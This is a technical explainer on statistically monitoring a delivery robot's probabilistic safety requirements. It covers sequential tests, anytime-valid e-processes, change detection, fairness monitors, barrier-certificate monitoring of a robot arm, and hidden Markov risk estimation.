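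One failure offsets about 54 clean encounters. Three failures are enough to reject the lower rate if at most 17 clean encounters come before the third.

The threshold of 19 limits the false-alarm rate to at most 1/19, or 5.3 per cent. Any record that ends with a ratio of at least 19 is at least 19 times as probable for a robot with the 3 per cent rate as for one with the 1 per cent rate. The probabilities of all such records add up to at most 1 for the 3 per cent robot, so they add up to at most 1/19 for the 1 per cent robot. The same reasoning limits the opposite error.

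The test takes an average of 288 encounters if the true rate is 1 per cent and 201 if it is 3 per cent, by Wald's approximations. A test with a fixed number of encounters would need about 520 for the same error probabilities. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error probabilities as low needs fewer observations on average at either of the two rates. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* puts the reduction in observations, compared with a fixed-size test, at 50 per cent or more in many cases.

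This optimality doesn't extend to the failure rates in between, where the average number of encounters can exceed the fixed number in some problems. Here the average peaks at roughly 390 encounters, for a true rate of about 1.8 per cent, so the test still needs fewer encounters than the fixed number. But at that rate it is about equally likely to accept or reject. A robot that fails 2 per cent of its encounters breaks the 0.99 requirement, and the test would accept it nearly 40 per cent of the time.

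The choice of hypotheses also determines where the burden of proof lies. A record of 145 clean encounters has a probability of 23 per cent if the failure rate is 1 per cent and 1.2 per cent if it is 3 per cent. The record is strong evidence against a rate of 3 per cent, but it doesn't show that the rate is at most 1 per cent. An engineer who needs evidence of compliance has to make 1 per cent the higher of the two rates. If the lower rate is 0.5 per cent, acceptance takes at least 585 clean encounters, and a robot whose true rate is 0.5 per cent would need about 1,700 encounters on average.

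Sequential testing suits a monitor because encounters arrive one at a time. *Monitoring Probabilistic Properties* (Grunske and Zhang, 2009) uses it in a monitor called ProMo. A probabilistic requirement has no yes-or-no acceptance condition that a monitor can check, so ProMo combines sequential testing with acceptance sampling, a factory inspection method in which an inspector accepts or rejects a whole batch after examining part of it. Grunske and Zhang validated ProMo in experiments on an example system that provides medical assistance in remote areas.

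The error bounds of Wald's test still hold for dependent observations if the tester calculates the likelihood ratio from a model that includes the dependence, though this calculation may be difficult. The formulas for the average number of observations no longer hold. The error bounds are not guaranteed if the tester multiplies by 3 and 0.98 as if encounters were independent.

### The cost of precision

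Wald's test decides between two rates. An engineer who wants to know the rate itself needs more data. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of samples that is sufficient whatever the true probability is. To estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent samples. For ε = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 18,445. Halving ε quadruples the number, so an accuracy of 0.005 takes 73,778 samples.

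Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for probabilities near one half, where the observed proportion varies most. If the engineer already knows that the probability is close to 0.99, about 380 samples should be enough for an accuracy of 0.01, using the bell-curve approximation. But that accuracy is of little use here, because an estimate of 0.99 ± 0.01 covers everything from a robot that never fails to one that fails twice as often as permitted.

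Testing directly whether failures are rare enough takes fewer encounters. If the failure rate were *r*, the probability of *n* encounters without a failure would be (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Once this falls below 5 per cent, a clean record is evidence, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below *r*. For *r* = 0.01 this takes 299 encounters, and for small *r* the number is roughly 3/*r*.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Independent encounters | Time at 1,000 a day |
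|---|---|---|
| Estimate the rate to within 0.01 | 18,445 | 18 days |
| Estimate the rate to within 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 5 years |
| Show a rate below 1 in 100 | 299, all clean | less than a day |
| Show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995, all clean | 3 days |
| Show a rate below 1 in a million | about 3 million, all clean | 8 years |

The last row shows why engineers use models and simulation for very rare events. One robot would have to run for eight years without a failure or a software change. A fleet of 100 robots could collect the data in a month if the robots and their streets were similar enough to share one failure rate.

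The numbers of encounters needed for a record without failures are also minimums. A robot that fails in 0.5 per cent of its encounters comfortably meets the requirement, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 encounters without a failure. An engineer can plan to allow one failure, which raises the number of encounters to 473, or two, which raises it to 628. The engineer has to make this choice before collecting the data, because extending a 299-encounter test after a failure gives the robot a second chance to pass that the 95 per cent confidence level doesn't account for.

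Dependence also increases the number of samples a clean record needs to show a rate below 1 per cent. With the correlation of 0.8 from the earlier example, the record needs 1,493 samples instead of 299. This is an increase by a factor of 5, whereas the effective sample size fell by a factor of 9, from 1,000 to 111. The effective sample size describes how precisely the samples estimate a proportion, and it doesn't apply to every other calculation.

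### Contracts with several thresholds

A count of passes and failures discards the difference between a robot that usually keeps 3 metres away and one that usually keeps 1.1. Benveniste, Haar and colleagues dealt with a similar loss of detail in the contracts between web services. In *QoS Monitoring of Soft Contracts for Transaction Based Web Services Orchestrations*, they consider a program that calls several outside services and has to promise its own customers a response time. ("QoS" stands for quality of service.)

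Such contracts usually contain a fixed limit. Measurements of a service that returns stock prices showed why this fits badly: 90 per cent of the answers arrived within 6.5 seconds, 95 per cent within 13.8 seconds and 98 per cent within 23.5 seconds. Even a limit of 23.5 seconds would be too low for one answer in 50, and it would badly undersell the service for the rest. Benveniste and colleagues therefore propose contracts that promise several such percentages. If *F<sub>S</sub>*(*x*) is the promised share of answers within time *x* and *F*(*x*) is the true share, the service breaks the contract if

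$$F(x) < F_S(x) \quad\text{for some } x.$$

Their first test checks one promised percentage at a time and is designed to detect when a service starts to break it. Each answer gets a score *X<sub>n</sub>*, which is 1 or 0 for on time or late, minus the promised share, divided by the standard deviation. The monitor keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero:

$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} - X_n - \varepsilon).$$

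For a requirement that 95 per cent of answers arrive within 13.8 seconds, with a tolerance ε of 0.1, each answer on time lowers the sum by 0.33 and each late answer raises it by 4.26. While the service meets this requirement, the sum keeps returning to zero. If more than about 7 per cent of answers are late, the sum tends to grow, and the monitor reports a violation when the sum crosses a threshold. With this tolerance, the monitor misses small breaches, in which between 5 and 7 per cent of answers are late, but raises fewer false alarms.

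The other test checks the whole distribution at once. Before deployment, the engineer simulates many sets of response times from the promised distribution. For each set, the engineer records the largest gap by which the observed share of answers within any time *x* falls below the promised share. These gaps arise by chance, and the threshold λ is a gap that 95 per cent of the simulated sets stay within. At run time, the monitor reports a violation if the largest gap in the real data reaches λ.

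Benveniste and colleagues present both tests as work in progress. One problem they leave open is that the customer's measurements include network delays, so a monitor may count a slow connection against a service.

The robot could have a contract of this kind for its closest distance in each encounter, such as at least 1 metre in 99 per cent of encounters and at least 1.5 metres in 90 per cent. If the robot only just meets both requirements, it comes within 1.5 metres about ten times as often as it comes within 1 metre. A few hundred encounters may therefore be enough to show that it has started coming within 1.5 metres more often, though they would not show directly that it breaks the 1-metre rule more often.

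### Comparing groups of people

Some requirements combine several probabilities. For example, a company might require that the robot's success rates with wheelchair users and with other people differ by at most 0.05. Henzinger and colleagues built their fairness monitors for expressions of this kind. One of their examples is a bank that lends to applicants from groups A and B. *Demographic parity* compares

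$$P(\text{loan} \mid A) - P(\text{loan} \mid B),$$

which should be close to zero. *Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison only among applicants who would repay the loan. Another example is a college that admits students above a cut-off grade, where *social burden* is the average amount that qualified students spend, for instance on private tuition, to reach the cut-off.

If the system is a Markov chain with visible states, the monitor for demographic parity works as follows:

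1. Each time an applicant from group A appears, it records 1 if the bank grants the loan and 0 if not. It does the same for group B.
2. It pairs the first result from A with the first from B, the second with the second, and so on, and subtracts one from the other. Each difference is −1, 0 or 1.
3. It averages the differences and uses Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around the average.

After *t* pairs, the interval extends on each side by

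$$(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}},$$

where *a* and *b* are the smallest and largest values a difference can take, here −1 and 1.

An earlier method, by Aws Albarghouthi and Samuel Vinitsky, calculates a separate interval for each probability and then combines the intervals. Each interval has to be wider than usual so that all of them hold at once. With 1,000 applicants from each group and 95 per cent confidence, the earlier method gives a margin of 0.094, compared with 0.086 for the paired method. The paired method's advantage grows with the number of probabilities in the expression.

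Suppose an expression multiplies the probability that the chain moves from state 1 to state 2 by the probability that it moves from state 1 to state 3. The chain can't make both moves on a single visit to state 1, so multiplying the two results from the same visit would always give zero. The monitor instead uses results from two different visits, which are independent. It stores counts of past results rather than their order, and draws a random order from the counts when it needs one, so its memory doesn't grow with the trace.

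Henzinger and colleagues prove that at any given time the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For users who check the output repeatedly, they also give a wider interval that, with the same probability, contains the true value at all times simultaneously.

The robot needs 73,778 pairs to guarantee an estimate of the difference between two success rates to within 0.01. If one encounter in 100 is with a wheelchair user, collecting that many pairs takes more than 7 million encounters, or about 20 years at 1,000 a day. Accepting an accuracy of 0.1 cuts the time to about 74 days, but a difference of 0.1 is ten times the failure rate that the requirement allows.

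Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitors on simulated versions of the lending and admissions examples. The simulations were Markov chains, so the true values were available for comparison. The monitors' intervals, averaged over ten runs, were centred on these values.

| Experiment with visible states | Size of expression | Average time per update | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, demographic parity | 1 | 13.0 microseconds | 15 |
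| Lending, equal opportunity | 5 | 21.6 microseconds | 29 |
| Admissions, social burden | 19 | 53.8 microseconds | 46 |

The simulated systems matched the monitors' assumptions, so the experiments test the algorithm and its speed but don't show whether real loan decisions behave like a Markov chain.

A separate experiment used a lending model with 171 states, most of whose details were hidden from the monitor. Updates took an average of 47 microseconds for demographic parity and 18 microseconds for a related measure, but the slowest took 0.2 and 3.2 seconds, respectively. A delay of 3.2 seconds hardly matters to a bank, but a robot's encounter could be over by then.

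When states are hidden, the interval also widens as the assumed limit on the mixing time increases. This limit was about 170,000 steps for the lending model. Henzinger and colleagues ran the monitor for about 700 million steps, until its estimate had nearly settled, and the interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. They calculated that a margin of 0.1 for demographic parity would take about 10¹² observations.

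Much of this need for observations comes from not knowing the mixing time accurately. In an artificial chain with eight states, a general-purpose formula gave an upper limit of 205 steps on the mixing time, while a sharper analysis of that chain gave 7.45. The sharper limit reduces the number of observations needed for the same margin by a factor of about 27.

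## Checking continuously while conditions change

The z-test and the record of 299 clean encounters are valid only for a single look at the data. But a monitor has to look again after every encounter, so that it can raise an alarm while somebody can still act. A single test at the end of the month would leave people exposed to a faulty robot until then.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

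A monitor that uses the exact binomial test reports a violation if a robot that fails exactly 1 per cent of its encounters would have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing at least as many failures as observed. The false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent if the monitor applies the test once, after a number of encounters fixed in advance. If it instead applies the test after every encounter, it raises an alarm at one failure within the first 5 encounters, two within 35, three within 82, and so on. A robot that fails exactly 1 per cent of its encounters then has an 11 per cent chance of triggering an alarm by its hundredth encounter.

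With repeated testing, the chance of a false positive keeps growing as more data arrive. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes a simulated comparison of two groups of pupils with no real difference between them. A single test at the 5 per cent level, run at the end, found a difference in 5.1 per cent of simulations, but testing 100 times along the way found a difference in 37.6 per cent. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), testing after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th, gave a false positive in about 35 per cent of simulations.

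With unlimited data, the chance of a false alarm typically approaches 100 per cent, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) both point out. The data set can grow a hundredfold any number of times. Each time, the old data make up only 1 per cent of the new total, so the z-score is almost a fresh draw with a fresh 5 per cent chance of crossing the line.

An engineer could divide the 5 per cent among the planned checks. With 1,000 checks, each one gets 0.005 per cent, and an alarm at the hundredth encounter requires eight failures instead of four. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, object that such corrections are too conservative because they ignore the dependence between the tests. The tests are dependent because neighbouring checks share nearly all their data.

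### A score that the monitor can check at any time

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) describe an alternative based on betting in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. A gambler doubts that the robot's violation rate is at most 1 per cent. She starts with 1 unit and, before each encounter, stakes 5 per cent of her money on a violation. A winning bet pays 100 times the stake, which is fair if the rate is 1 per cent. An encounter without a violation therefore multiplies her money by 0.95, and a violation multiplies it by 0.95 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95.

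If the probability of a violation is *r*, the expected factor is

$$5.95\,r + 0.95\,(1-r) = 0.95 + 5r,$$

which is at most 1 whenever *r* is at most 0.01. She can't expect to make money from a robot that meets the requirement, so if she becomes rich, that is evidence against it. Her money is an example of an e-process, a running score of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops, provided the hypothesis is true.

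The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. Ville's inequality, named after Jean Ville, limits how often this happens by mistake:

1. Pick any number of encounters *n*, and suppose the gambler stops when her score reaches 20, or after *n* encounters if it never does.
2. No bet has an expected gain, so her expected score when she stops is at most 1.
3. If she reaches 20 with probability *q*, her expected score is at least 20*q*, because the score is never negative.
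4. So *q* is at most 1/20, or 5 per cent. This holds for every *n*, and therefore for the whole run, however long it lasts.

The table compares the score with the repeated binomial test.

| Failures | Repeated 5% test: alarm if they occur within | Betting score: alarm if they occur within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 encounters | no alarm |
| 2 | 35 encounters | 13 encounters |
| 3 | 82 encounters | 48 encounters |
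| 4 | 137 encounters | 84 encounters |

For a robot with a rate of exactly 1 per cent, the score has about a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching 20 within 100 encounters, compared with 11 per cent for the repeated test.

The argument requires only that, given everything that has happened so far, the next encounter has at most a 1 per cent chance of a violation. Encounters need not be independent, and the rate need not be constant. This condition is stricter than a limit on the long-run average. A robot that fails in 0.1 per cent of its encounters in dry weather and 1.5 per cent in wet weather could average less than 1 per cent and still trigger an alarm on a rainy day, and the 5 per cent limit would not apply to that alarm.

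If the true rate is 5 per cent, the logarithm of the score grows by an average of

$$0.05 \ln 5.95 + 0.95 \ln 0.95 \approx 0.0404$$

per encounter. Reaching 20 therefore takes roughly ln 20 / 0.0404, or 74 encounters. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, prove a formula of this form for likelihood ratios, with a correction term. The correction matters here because the score can only cross 20 through a violation, which multiplies it by 5.95 and usually carries it well past the line. The true average lies between 74 and 118 encounters.

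The gambler could choose a stake other than 5 per cent. If the robot's failure rate is known, the best stake makes the score equal to the likelihood ratio of Wald's sequential test. For a failure rate of 5 per cent, this reduces the figure of 74 only to 73. If the rate is unknown, she can divide her money among several stakes or adjust the stake as she learns, as long as she sets it before each encounter.

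Betting the other way can provide evidence that the robot complies. To test the hypothesis that the rate is at least 1 per cent, the monitor can multiply a second score by 1.005 after a clean encounter and by 0.505 after a violation. This score reaches 20 after 601 clean encounters, about twice the 299 that a fixed test needs. Unlike the fixed test, this one can continue after a violation, though each violation adds about 137 to the number of clean encounters needed. A robot with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would need about 1,900 encounters on average.

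The monitor can also run one score for every candidate rate and keep the rates whose score has never reached 20. These rates form a confidence sequence, which *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) describes as a confidence interval that is valid at all times simultaneously. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) credits the general betting method to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. After 100 encounters with five failures, scores with a stake like the gambler's rule out every rate below about 1.2 per cent. A calculation planned in advance for exactly 100 encounters would rule out every rate below 2.0 per cent. The first bound is weaker because it must stay valid whenever the monitor checks.

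### Testing a learned safety certificate

A monitor can bet on quantities other than violations. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, apply the method to a function meant to prove a system safe. This function, a barrier certificate *B*, assigns every state a nonnegative number that is at least 1 outside the safe region. While the system is safe, the expected value of *B* at the next step must not exceed its present value. The reasoning behind Ville's inequality then shows that the system leaves the safe region with probability at most *B*(*x*<sub>0</sub>), where *x*<sub>0</sub> is the starting state. A certificate with the value 0.01 at the start of an encounter would guarantee the delivery robot's 0.99 probability of safety.

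Engineers often train *B* as a neural network on sample runs, so it may be wrong in states that the samples missed, or become wrong when conditions change. Cao and colleagues test the hypothesis

$$E[B(x_{t+1}) \mid \text{the run so far}] \le B(x_t) \quad\text{at every step } t.$$

If δ is the change in *B* from one step to the next, the monitor multiplies its score by 1 + λδ. A rise in *B* from 0.10 to 0.12 with λ = 5 multiplies the score by 1.1. The monitor must choose the stake λ before it sees the change, and uses

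$$\lambda_t = \min\left\{\max\left(\frac{S_t}{Q_t},\, 0\right),\; 100,\; \frac{1}{B(x_t)}\right\}.$$

Here *S<sub>t</sub>* is a sum of past changes and *Q<sub>t</sub>* is a sum of their squares. Older terms in both sums lose 8 per cent of their weight at every step. The monitor therefore bets more when *B* has recently been rising steadily, and doesn't bet at all when *B* has been falling. The limit 1/*B*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) keeps the score from becoming negative, since *B* can't fall below zero.

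A simpler rule is to always stake 1/*B*(*x<sub>t</sub>*), which makes the score equal to *B*(*x<sub>t</sub>*)/*B*(*x*<sub>0</sub>). This rule is just as valid but less flexible. If *B* starts at 0.1, the score reaches 20 only when *B* reaches 2.

Cao and colleagues compared the two rules on simulated systems, with 1,000 starting states, 1,000 runs from each and up to 400 steps per run. They proved two certificates valid and found counterexamples to two others. These are the results with the alarm at 20:

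| System | Certificate | Highest alarm rate from any start (adaptive / simple) | Starts with an alarm rate above 5% (adaptive / simple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional polynomial system | valid | 0.9% / 4.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Van der Pol oscillator | valid | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| The same oscillator, disturbed from step 100 | invalid | 92.0% / 100% | 82.1% / 18.1% |
| Neural controller and certificate | invalid | 96.3% / 69.4% | 79.0% / 24.0% |

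Both rules kept false alarms below 5 per cent, as the theory requires. The adaptive rule detected the invalid certificates from far more starting states than the other rule did. Much of this advantage depends on giving less weight to old changes in *B*. Without this discounting, *S<sub>t</sub>* is *B*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) − *B*(*x*<sub>0</sub>), so an early fall in *B* can hide a later rise.

An alarm means that the data no longer support the certificate, but it doesn't predict an accident. In a version of the oscillator experiment with a higher threshold early in the run, 47 per cent of the disturbed runs raised an alarm and none left the safe region. A system can also leave the safe region without an alarm, either by bad luck under a valid certificate or too fast for the evidence to build up.

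### A robot arm with injected faults

Cao and colleagues also monitored a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, the model controlled an arm that had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or place a wine bottle on a rack. They trained one certificate per task on 20 fault-free runs and then injected six kinds of fault, such as rotating the movement commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if it left a box-shaped workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm locked its brakes.

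| 180 runs with faults | No stop | Stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Left the workspace | 83 | 19 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 10 |

Evaluating the certificate and updating the score took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per control step, less than 1 per cent of the step's 50 milliseconds. Some faults moved the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence.

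These figures come from an "impatient" setting, which uses a lower threshold early in the run. Cao and colleagues chose a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, but in this setting their theorem guarantees only a rate of at most about 27 per cent. With a constant threshold, which guarantees at most 10 per cent, 40 runs left the workspace instead of 19. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm in either setting. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a rate of 9 per cent would produce no alarms in 30 runs about 6 per cent of the time.

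The guarantee also applies to each episode separately, because the monitor resets its score to 1 at the start of every run. At a level of 5 per cent, a thousand episodes with a sound certificate can produce about 50 false alarms. A delivery robot that treats each of a thousand daily encounters as an episode could therefore make about 50 unnecessary stops a day. If an engineer needs one limit for all the episodes together, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the 5 per cent among them. With a thousand episodes, this raises the threshold from 20 to 20,000, and a score growing at a steady rate takes about 3.3 times as long to reach it.

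The gambler's score for the delivery robot avoids this problem because it runs across all encounters without a reset, but that makes it work poorly when conditions change.

### When the failure rate changes

Suppose the robot has 1,000 clean encounters before a software update raises its failure rate to 5 per cent. By then its score has fallen to 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. Reaching the alarm threshold of 20 would take 31 failures in a row, or roughly 1,340 encounters at the new rate. Without the 1,000 clean encounters, it would take roughly 74.

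Averages over the whole past have the same weakness. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor for machine-learning models whose data drift after release. It uses test data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate. It then uses a confidence sequence to calculate a lower bound on the error rate in use, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. This separates harmful changes from harmless ones, such as a change in the mix of cases that the model handles equally well. But when the data drift, the monitor tracks what they call the running risk, the average expected error since release. If a robot fails in 0.2 per cent of its first 10,000 encounters and 5 per cent from then on, its average failure rate stays within 1 per cent for another 2,000 encounters, during which the robot comes too close to about 100 people.

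A sliding window like the one in MaC avoids this, but its length is hard to choose. A window of 1,000 encounters reacts slowly to a change, and a window of 100 holds little data. If the alarm requires four failures in the shorter window, a robot that fails 2 per cent of its encounters triggers it in only 14 per cent of windows. A robot that fails exactly 1 per cent still has at least a 17 per cent chance of a false alarm in 1,000 encounters. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo point out in *E-detectors* (2022) that the best length depends on the size of the change, which the engineer doesn't know.

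Restarting the score every morning is another option, and it works well if the change comes overnight. If the change comes at noon, the score will already have fallen so far that the alarm probably won't sound until the next day.

Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new score at every encounter and keeping all the old ones. One of the scores then begins exactly when the change happens, whenever that is. The monitor raises an alarm when either the sum or the maximum of the scores reaches a threshold *A*. It doesn't have to store them all, because if *L<sub>n</sub>* is the factor for the latest encounter (5.95 or 0.95), then

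$$M_n^{\text{sum}} = L_n\,(M_{n-1}^{\text{sum}} + 1), \qquad M_n^{\text{max}} = L_n \max(M_{n-1}^{\text{max}},\, 1).$$

When the factors are likelihood ratios, these are the classical Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and CUSUM, which *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) traces to the 1950s and 1960s. The running sum that Benveniste and colleagues used for late web services has the same form on a logarithmic scale.

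The guarantee is weaker than Ville's inequality. If the robot complies, each score has an expected value of at most 1 when the monitor stops, so the expected sum is at most the expected number of encounters. The sum is at least *A* at the alarm, so the average time to a false alarm is at least *A* encounters. A threshold of 20 would guarantee an average of only 20 encounters before a false alarm. With a threshold of 100,000, a robot with 1,000 encounters a day goes at least 100 days on average before a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) adds that the probability of a false alarm within the first *m* encounters is at most *m*/*A*, so for this robot it is at most 1 per cent on the first day.

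To limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, an engineer can give each new score a smaller starting value, so that all the starting values add up to at most 1. A threshold of 20 then keeps that chance within 5 per cent. However, as Shin and colleagues note, later changes take longer to detect. If the score that begins at encounter *s* starts at 1/(*s*(*s* + 1)), detecting a rate of 5 per cent takes roughly 420 encounters after 1,000 clean ones and roughly 640 after 100,000.

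The next table compares the methods for a robot that has 1,000 encounters without a failure on its first day and fails in 5 per cent of encounters from the second morning on. The delays are rough estimates, like the 74 encounters above.

| Method | Encounters from the change to the alarm | False alarms at a rate of exactly 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One score, alarm at 20 | 1,340 | at most 5% over the whole run |
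| Window of 100, alarm at 4 failures | 80 | at least 17% per 1,000 encounters |
| Window of 1,000, alarm at 16 failures | 320 | about 5% for a single window, more as it slides |
| New score every morning, alarm at 20 | 74 | at most 5% a day |
| Maximum of all scores, alarm at 100,000 | 285 | none for at least 100 days on average |
| Weighted sum of all scores, alarm at 20 | 420 | at most 5% over the whole run |

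The daily restart looks best only because the change happens overnight. For a robot whose software, streets and weather keep changing, the maximum or sum of all scores is the better default, with a threshold based on how many false alarms the operator can handle.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They looked for a change in the average points difference from at most −1 to above 1, and required an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. The monitor detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. They didn't have to assume a particular distribution for the scores, only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. Detection is faster when the change is larger. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for harmful changes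 in a machine-learning model, the expected delay is inversely related to the increase in expected loss.

### Outcomes that arrive late

All these methods require the outcome of each encounter. The robot's own distance readings arrive immediately, but if its perception software misses a person, the failure may go unnoticed until somebody complains or an engineer reviews the video. If the review takes a week and the failure rate rises to 5 per cent, the robot will have 7,000 encounters and come too close to about 350 people before the monitor receives the first outcome from after the change.

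Processing outcomes in the wrong order can raise the false-alarm rate, though delay alone doesn't. A complaint may arrive within an hour, while an encounter only counts as clean once the review has found nothing. A monitor that processes outcomes as they arrive would therefore process the failures first, and its score could reach 20 even for a robot that complies. To avoid this, the monitor can wait until each encounter's review period ends and process the encounters in the order they happened.

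In the meantime, engineers can watch substitutes such as changes in the system's inputs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, where it can take weeks to establish which payments were fraudulent. Solozobov added artificial changes to the data and hid the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of substitute measures detected every change that affected the inputs. It missed the changes in which the transactions looked the same but their relation to fraud had changed. No method that uses only the inputs can detect such a change.

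The delivery robot has both problems. More night-time deliveries would alter the camera images and could set off an alarm even if the robot handled the dark well. Worn brakes would make the robot stop later without changing the images. To detect worn brakes, an engineer would need to monitor a different substitute, such as the measured stopping distance, and would have to think of that failure beforehand.

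### Outcomes that an intervention hides

Sometimes the outcome is missing because someone intervened. If a remote operator stops the robot 1.5 metres from a person, no one can observe whether it would have stopped by itself.

Suppose an operator steps in during 30 of 1,000 encounters and the robot comes too close in 5 of the others. Counting the 30 as successes gives a violation rate of 0.5 per cent. This is correct for the robot and operator together, but it doesn't show how safe the robot would be without the operator. Leaving the 30 out gives almost the same figure, 5 in 970, because it removes the encounters that looked most dangerous. From these data alone, the robot's own rate could be anywhere from 0.5 per cent, if none of the 30 would have been violations, to 3.5 per cent, if all of them would have been. Recording more encounters of the same kind won't narrow this range.

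The experiment with the robot arm shows how large this effect can be. Cao and colleagues ran each test twice from the same starting state and with the same random seed, once with the protective stop and once without it. The arm left the workspace in 11 per cent of the faulty runs with the stop and in 46 per cent without it. An engineer who saw only the first set of runs would think the arm was fairly safe. The second set also shows that in at least 54 of the 137 runs with an alarm, the arm would have stayed inside the workspace without the stop, although the fault was real in each of them.

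An engineer cannot repeat a street encounter with the same pedestrian to see what would have happened if the operator had not intervened. The engineer can count every intervention as a violation, which is safe but penalises a cautious operator. Otherwise, the engineer has to estimate the outcome using a model of how the robot and the person would have moved.

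## Computing the risk of violation from a model

A monitor can use a model of how the robot and the people around it move to calculate the probability of a violation in the current encounter, without waiting for hundreds of outcomes. The model can also fill in the outcomes that an intervention hides.

Suppose the robot is approaching a blind corner. An engineer knows from past deliveries that somebody is behind the corner 10 per cent of the time. The robot's detector picks up 90 per cent of the people there and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nobody is there. At the moment it is silent. Either it has missed somebody, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or nobody is there and it is correctly silent, which has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The probability that a person is behind the corner is therefore

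$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.855} \approx 0.012.$$

If somebody is there, the robot comes too close with probability 0.3, so the risk of a violation is about 0.0035. This is below 0.01, so the robot can carry on.

Suppose that heavy rain cuts the detection rate to 60 per cent. The probability of a missed person rises to 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, the probability that somebody is behind the corner is 0.045, and the risk is 0.013, so the robot should slow down. The detector reports nobody in both cases, so a monitor whose model still contains the 90 per cent figure would still report a risk of 0.0035 in the rain. With the other numbers unchanged, the robot should slow down when the detection rate is below about 70 per cent.

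Limiting the risk to 0.01 at every moment is stricter than requiring a 0.99 success rate averaged over encounters, so a robot that meets the average requirement can still set off alarms in its riskiest encounters.

### Updating the probabilities with each reading

For a sequence of readings, the monitor can use a hidden Markov model. The model has a probability *P*(*s*, *s*′) of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ and a probability *O*(*s*, *z*) of getting the reading *z* in state *s*. The monitor keeps a belief *b<sub>t</sub>*, which gives the probability of each state after *t* readings. When the next reading *z* arrives, the new belief is

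$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(s', z)\,\sum_s b_t(s)\,P(s,s')}{\sum_u O(u, z)\,\sum_s b_t(s)\,P(s,u)}.$$

The sum over *s* predicts where the system has moved since the last reading. Multiplying by *O*(*s*′, *z*) gives more weight to states in which the reading was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If *r*(*s*) is the probability of a violation from state *s*, the current risk is

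$$R = \sum_s b_t(s)\, r(s).$$

The corner has two states, "person" and "nobody". Suppose that each second, a person at the corner stays with probability 0.8, and someone arrives at an empty corner with probability 0.02. After the first silent reading, the probability of a person is 0.012. The predicted probability for the next second is 0.012 × 0.8 + 0.988 × 0.02, or about 0.029. A second silent reading would lower this to 0.003. A detection would instead raise it to 0.35, and the risk to about 0.1.

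The update assumes that each reading depends only on the present state. If a parked van hides the person from the detector, a second reading with no detection adds no information to the first, but the monitor will still count it as new evidence. An engineer can avoid this by adding a state for "person behind a van".

### Missing readings

If a reading never arrives, the monitor can use the same model to make its prediction and skip the weighting by the reading. At the corner, one missing reading after the first silent one raises the probability of a person from 0.012 to 0.029 and the risk to 0.0087. A second missing reading raises the risk to 0.013, and the monitor gives a warning because it has gone too long without a reading. A monitor that ignored the gap would still report a risk of 0.0035.

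*Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) developed this idea to monitor software. Monitoring slows a program down, so engineers sometimes switch the monitor off for part of a run, which leaves gaps in the trace. Stoller and colleagues wanted to find the probability that the whole run, including the unseen events, satisfies an ordinary temporal formula.

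The verdict depends on the state of the finite-state machine for the formula as well as the system's state, so the algorithm keeps a probability for each pair of a system state and a machine state. The monitor can track the machine's state exactly if it observes every event, but not after a gap, because the hidden events may have moved the machine. In a gap, the algorithm weights every event that could have occurred by its probability under the model. If the length of the gap is unknown, it also averages over the possible lengths. The probability that the run satisfies the formula is the total probability of the pairs with an accepting machine state, divided by the total for all pairs.

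In the case study, every command to an instrument on a Mars rover must lead to a success report, with no failure report in between. In a small example model, a command that has reached an instrument produces a report with probability 0.93, and the report is a success with probability 0.97. If a gap hides the one event after the command reaches the instrument, that event was a success report with probability 0.93 × 0.97, or about 0.90.

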